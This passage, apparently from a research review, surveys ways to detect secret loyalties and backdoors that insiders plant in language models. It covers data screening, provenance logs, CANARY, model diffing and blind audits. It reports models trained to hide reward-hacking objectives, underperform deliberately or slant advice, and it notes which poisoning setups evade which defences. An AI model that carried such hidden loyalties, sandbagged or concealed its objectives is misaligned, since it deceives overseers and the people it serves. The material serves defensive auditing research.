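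Later work has not settled how well Lamerton and Roger's results hold up, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. *LoyalLens*, probably a product of the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* in July 2026, planted loyalties to fictional principals in the 1.5B Qwen model. The project claims to distinguish loyal models from clean ones perfectly by inspecting their internal activity. But its clean model was trained almost identically to the loyal one, apart from about 120 tokens of answers, and a developer investigating an insider would rarely have such a close match to compare against. The results are self-reported and have not been peer reviewed.

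Lamerton is also supervising further research with Joe Kwon at MATS, a research training programme. The project description, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, lists two open questions: how broad a planted loyalty can be, and whether someone can plant it without human overseers noticing. They also plan to test data monitoring, audits and further training as defences, including on leading developers' models.

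## Which checks could notice what refusals do not show?

If a model favours a shipping company but still refuses to write scam messages, a refusal benchmark will not detect the preference. The preference might still leave traces in the training data, in the developer's records, inside the model, or in answers that a patient auditor could collect. Researchers have developed checks for each of these places, mostly to find openly harmful behaviour, and have tested only some of them on anything like a loyalty.

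### Reading the training data

Reading the training data works regardless of what the model refuses, and the tester does not have to guess the activation condition. In Lamerton and Roger's study, a cheap model that sampled the training data found evidence that questioning the trained model had missed. Egler's auditing agent did better with only the training file than with only the two models. A developer can also read the data before paying for training.

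Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave models a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried reliably prevented this, even when the defender knew what to look for.

Data screening is still useful, because the same kind of defence worked on cruder attacks. In a standard backdoor dataset, an AI judge flagged every poisoned example. It also flagged 6 per cent of the other examples, which Draganov and colleagues attribute to content that was objectionable for other reasons.

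The experiment also gave the attacker more control than most insiders would have. Most of the tests used only poisoned training data, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An insider who could reach only a small part of a developer's post-training data might not be able to produce the effect. A simple backdoor may need less access. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

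Draganov's team did not formally test whether a person reading the data would notice what the AI judges missed. They conclude that developers should combine data checks with audits of the trained model and with records of where the data came from.

### Recording who changed what

Good records would reveal 250 unapproved examples among a million, even if each read like sound advice about freight. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training record can contain: the dataset versions and sampling rules, the training code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware, and the run's times and logs. The developer signs the record cryptographically and ties it to a hash of the finished model file, so anyone can confirm that it describes the model they have. To find an insider, an investigator would also need to know who made each change and who approved it.

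Provenance checks depend least on what the insider planted, but they can't expose bad data that a dishonest executive has approved. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that a signed record of how software was built does not by itself prove that the software is safe.

Developers may not keep such records yet. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that frontier companies audited only the trained model. If so, an insider could replace the deployed model with a disloyal copy that was never audited, without poisoning any data. A record tied to the exact model file could expose the switch if someone checked it against the file that was running.

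Forethought recommends that companies prevent such swaps, track all training data in a tamper-proof way and audit the result. It expects audits without data tracking to ultimately be insufficient against the most dangerous attacks. It also suggests keeping the training data for auditors, since it could give them clues about what to test. It advises extra caution with data generated partway through a training run, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could design data specifically for it.

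### How CANARY looks inside a model

Training can change a model's internal activity before it changes any answers, as OpenAI's researchers found with the toxic persona feature. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method for detecting such changes without reading any answers.

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the individual numbers are hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers found that feature using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to describe hidden states in terms of features. Its encoder converts a hidden state into a list of feature strengths and keeps only the largest few, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those. Because the network learns to rebuild the original as accurately as possible from so few features, they tend to correspond to recognisable things,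 such as a subject or a writing style. In Parekh's experiments, the rebuilt states accounted for 74 to 88 per cent of the variation in the originals.

CANARY uses the sparse autoencoder as a filter:

1. The auditor trains it on hidden states from a layer near the middle of the reference model.
2. The auditor gives the same 10 to 30 prompts to the reference model and the fine-tuned model, records both hidden states at the last token of each prompt, and subtracts one from the other.
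3. The encoder converts the difference into features, and the software sets to zero those that mainly reflect style, such as formatting and punctuation.
4. The decoder rebuilds the difference from the remaining features, and the software squares its length to get a score for the prompt.
5. The auditor averages the scores and compares the result with that of a fine-tuned model known to be clean.

In symbols, the score for a prompt x is

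S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_tuned − h_reference)))‖²

where h is a hidden state, Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and mask removes the style features.

In an invented example, fine-tuning changes three features: bullet points by 0.9, drug doses by 0.3 and recklessness by 0.4. If the features are independent, the squared length of the whole change is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 1.06, most of it due to bullet points. Removing that feature leaves a score of 0.25, which reflects only the change in content. A clean model that had only learned to use bullet points would score close to zero.

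### Would CANARY respond to a loyalty?

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, some of it harmful. When harmful examples made up 1 per cent of the data, CANARY separated contaminated from clean training with an AUROC of 1.000 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.997 to 1.000). A method that exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs found no harmful answers until the share reached 7.5 per cent.

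The paper's abstract reports the result at 1 per cent contamination for four model architectures, but the detailed results show it only for the Qwen model. The other three models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters. At 5 per cent contamination, three of the four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82. Using a small LoRA adapter lowered the Qwen model's AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86, which matters to providers such as Microsoft that use LoRA for customers' fine-tuning jobs.

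CANARY's perfect scores may also partly reflect some other difference between the contaminated and clean training runs. The gap between the average contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1 per cent contamination and 3.67 at 20 per cent. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful data, so twenty times as much of it should have widened the gap far more. The AUROC also seems to compare scores for individual prompts, so it gives little information about how much the average score varies between clean models.

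Parekh also trained the Qwen model on two kinds of harmless data, a legal persona and random tokens. Both gave an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. This is good for honest customers, because a harmless change of character did not raise an alarm. But CANARY may also miss a secret loyalty. A model that slants freight bids gives no openly harmful advice, so its CANARY result may be closer to the result for the legal persona than to the one for bad medical advice.

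The formula does not refer to harm, so it isn't obvious why CANARY missed the persona. Perhaps learning to sound like a lawyer barely changed how the model processed the test prompts. If so, an auditor would have to guess the subject of a planted loyalty in advance, and would need prompts about freight to detect loyalty to a shipping company. Parekh did not test CANARY on a planted loyalty, so it is unknown whether it would respond to one. A developer would also struggle to use CANARY on its own post-training, because it needs a trusted reference model and a clean training run for comparison.

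### Other ways to compare two models

The general name for looking for what training changed in a model is model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, propose a version that needs only the scores, called logits, that each model assigns to possible next tokens. For each token v, the software calculates

Δ(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the reference model.

It lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each of many points in ordinary web text, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else. Similarly, a model loyal to the shipping owner might give the company's name a slightly higher score in an article about the weather, even if it never writes the name.

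In a single pass over models with planted biases, Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them. This suggests that model diffing can respond to a disposition unrelated to refusals, though it missed most of the biases. Diff Mining also outperformed an earlier method based on internal activity, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. That is still far less dilution than 250 examples in a million.

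Both kinds of comparison can also miss a disposition that rarely shows. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper, tested two methods, one based on a sparse autoencoder, on a model trained to give harmful advice and another trained to assume that the user was a woman. Both methods found the harmful advice but missed the assumption, which rarely showed on the 1,000 WildChat prompts used for the comparison. The differences they reported for the second model were real, but were side effects of its training.

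*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) came closer to testing a loyalty. One of its five kinds of backdoor made Qwen3.5-4B take a negative view of Elon Musk. An AI judge rated all of the model's answers to new prompts about Musk as negative, compared with 1 per cent of its answers to other prompts. Hostility to a person differs from service to one, but like a loyalty, it concerns someone's interests and doesn't require the model to comply with harmful requests.

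Their most successful method subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions in which the change pushes the model's internal activity, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, it placed a word connected with the planted behaviour among its first ten. Two of the settings were versions of the Musk model, so the method succeeded on at least one of them.

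A real auditor would find these lists harder to use than Petrowitsch and colleagues did, because they scored each method by the position of words they had chosen in advance, such as "reckless" and "promises" for the Musk model. An auditor would have to pick the important words out of the list without knowing them beforehand, and could not tell from "reckless" whom the model dislikes. For every method they tested, at least one attempt to hide a backdoor from it succeeded.

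The study also shows why a change in refusals is ambiguous even when a check examines the model's internals. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. In the LoRA version, the comparison ranked refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly, but it ranked them just as highly for a harmless control model that had learned to refuse every harmful request. The words showed that training had affected refusals, which ordinary safety training also does.

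*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the auditor briefly trains the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but it is still unclear how useful it is compared with other audits.

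### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators examine a suspect model without knowing what its makers planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known such experiment in 2025, using a model that had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that rates answers during training. The model had also been trained to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams discovered it. Kocher and colleagues describe the task as uncovering 52 hidden biases and report that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' time.

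Three of the four teams succeeded. This is encouraging because the model's objective was to get high ratings, not to help with anything dangerous, so a refusal benchmark would have been a poor way to look for it. But four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate. If the teams were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 99 per cent.

Another audit in 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, went much worse. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and classified only one of the five correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning the models and reading their answers was not enough to identify the two underperformers. Deliberate underperformance resembles a quiet loyalty in one way, since in both cases an auditor sees an answer that could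 be an honest mistake.

AuditBench, the collection of models with planted behaviours, can be used to compare questioning a model with looking inside it. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents describing their own behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. They lowered the agent's success by three or four percentage points on models given the stronger training against confessing.

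One of the models argued selectively against the regulation of AI. This slant in ordinary advice is fairly close to a loyalty. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and criticism of governments and so gave it topics to ask about. It succeeded in 15 with a tool that tried many varied openings. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. On another model, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, which was directly relevant, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

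Direct questions can reveal a preference that is always active. Draganov and colleagues asked their models about their favourite things and had an AI judge flag answers that seemed off. The judge flagged the model with a preference for Reagan in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean model in 30 per cent of evaluations. Petri, the automated auditor, hardly distinguished the two models. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference was active only under a certain condition. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to detect a systematic political bias fairly easily, but this may be true only of a bias that appears without a particular prompt.

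### The checks compared

In the last column, a planted loyalty includes any deliberately trained preference for or against a person or country, even if the model did not actively pursue anyone's interests.

| Check | What it needs | What it has detected | Has anyone tried it on a planted loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the training data | The data, and a reader able to recognise the problem | Openly violent examples; every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset | Yes. It worked for Lamerton and Roger, whose examples were overt, but not reliably for Draganov and colleagues |
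| Provenance records | Tamper-proof logs kept from the start, and honest approvers | Designed to reveal unapproved changes, whatever they teach | No known trial |
| CANARY | Hidden states, a trusted reference model and a clean fine-tuned model | Harmful medical advice at 1% of the training data | No |
| Comparing output scores | Next-token scores from both models | Words related to about a third of the planted biases in Kocher and colleagues' test | Partly. Petrowitsch and colleagues included a hostile view of Musk |
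| Comparing weights | The weights of both models | Relevant words in 11 of 12 settings | Partly, on the same Musk model |
| Egler's auditing agent | The training file and both models | Just over half of harmful fine-tunes, at a 1% false positive rate | No |
| Blind audits | The suspect model, time and varied questions | A hidden reward-seeking objective, found by three of four teams | Yes. Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed unless they knew the politician; Sheshadri and colleagues included a preference for Russia among 14 behaviours |
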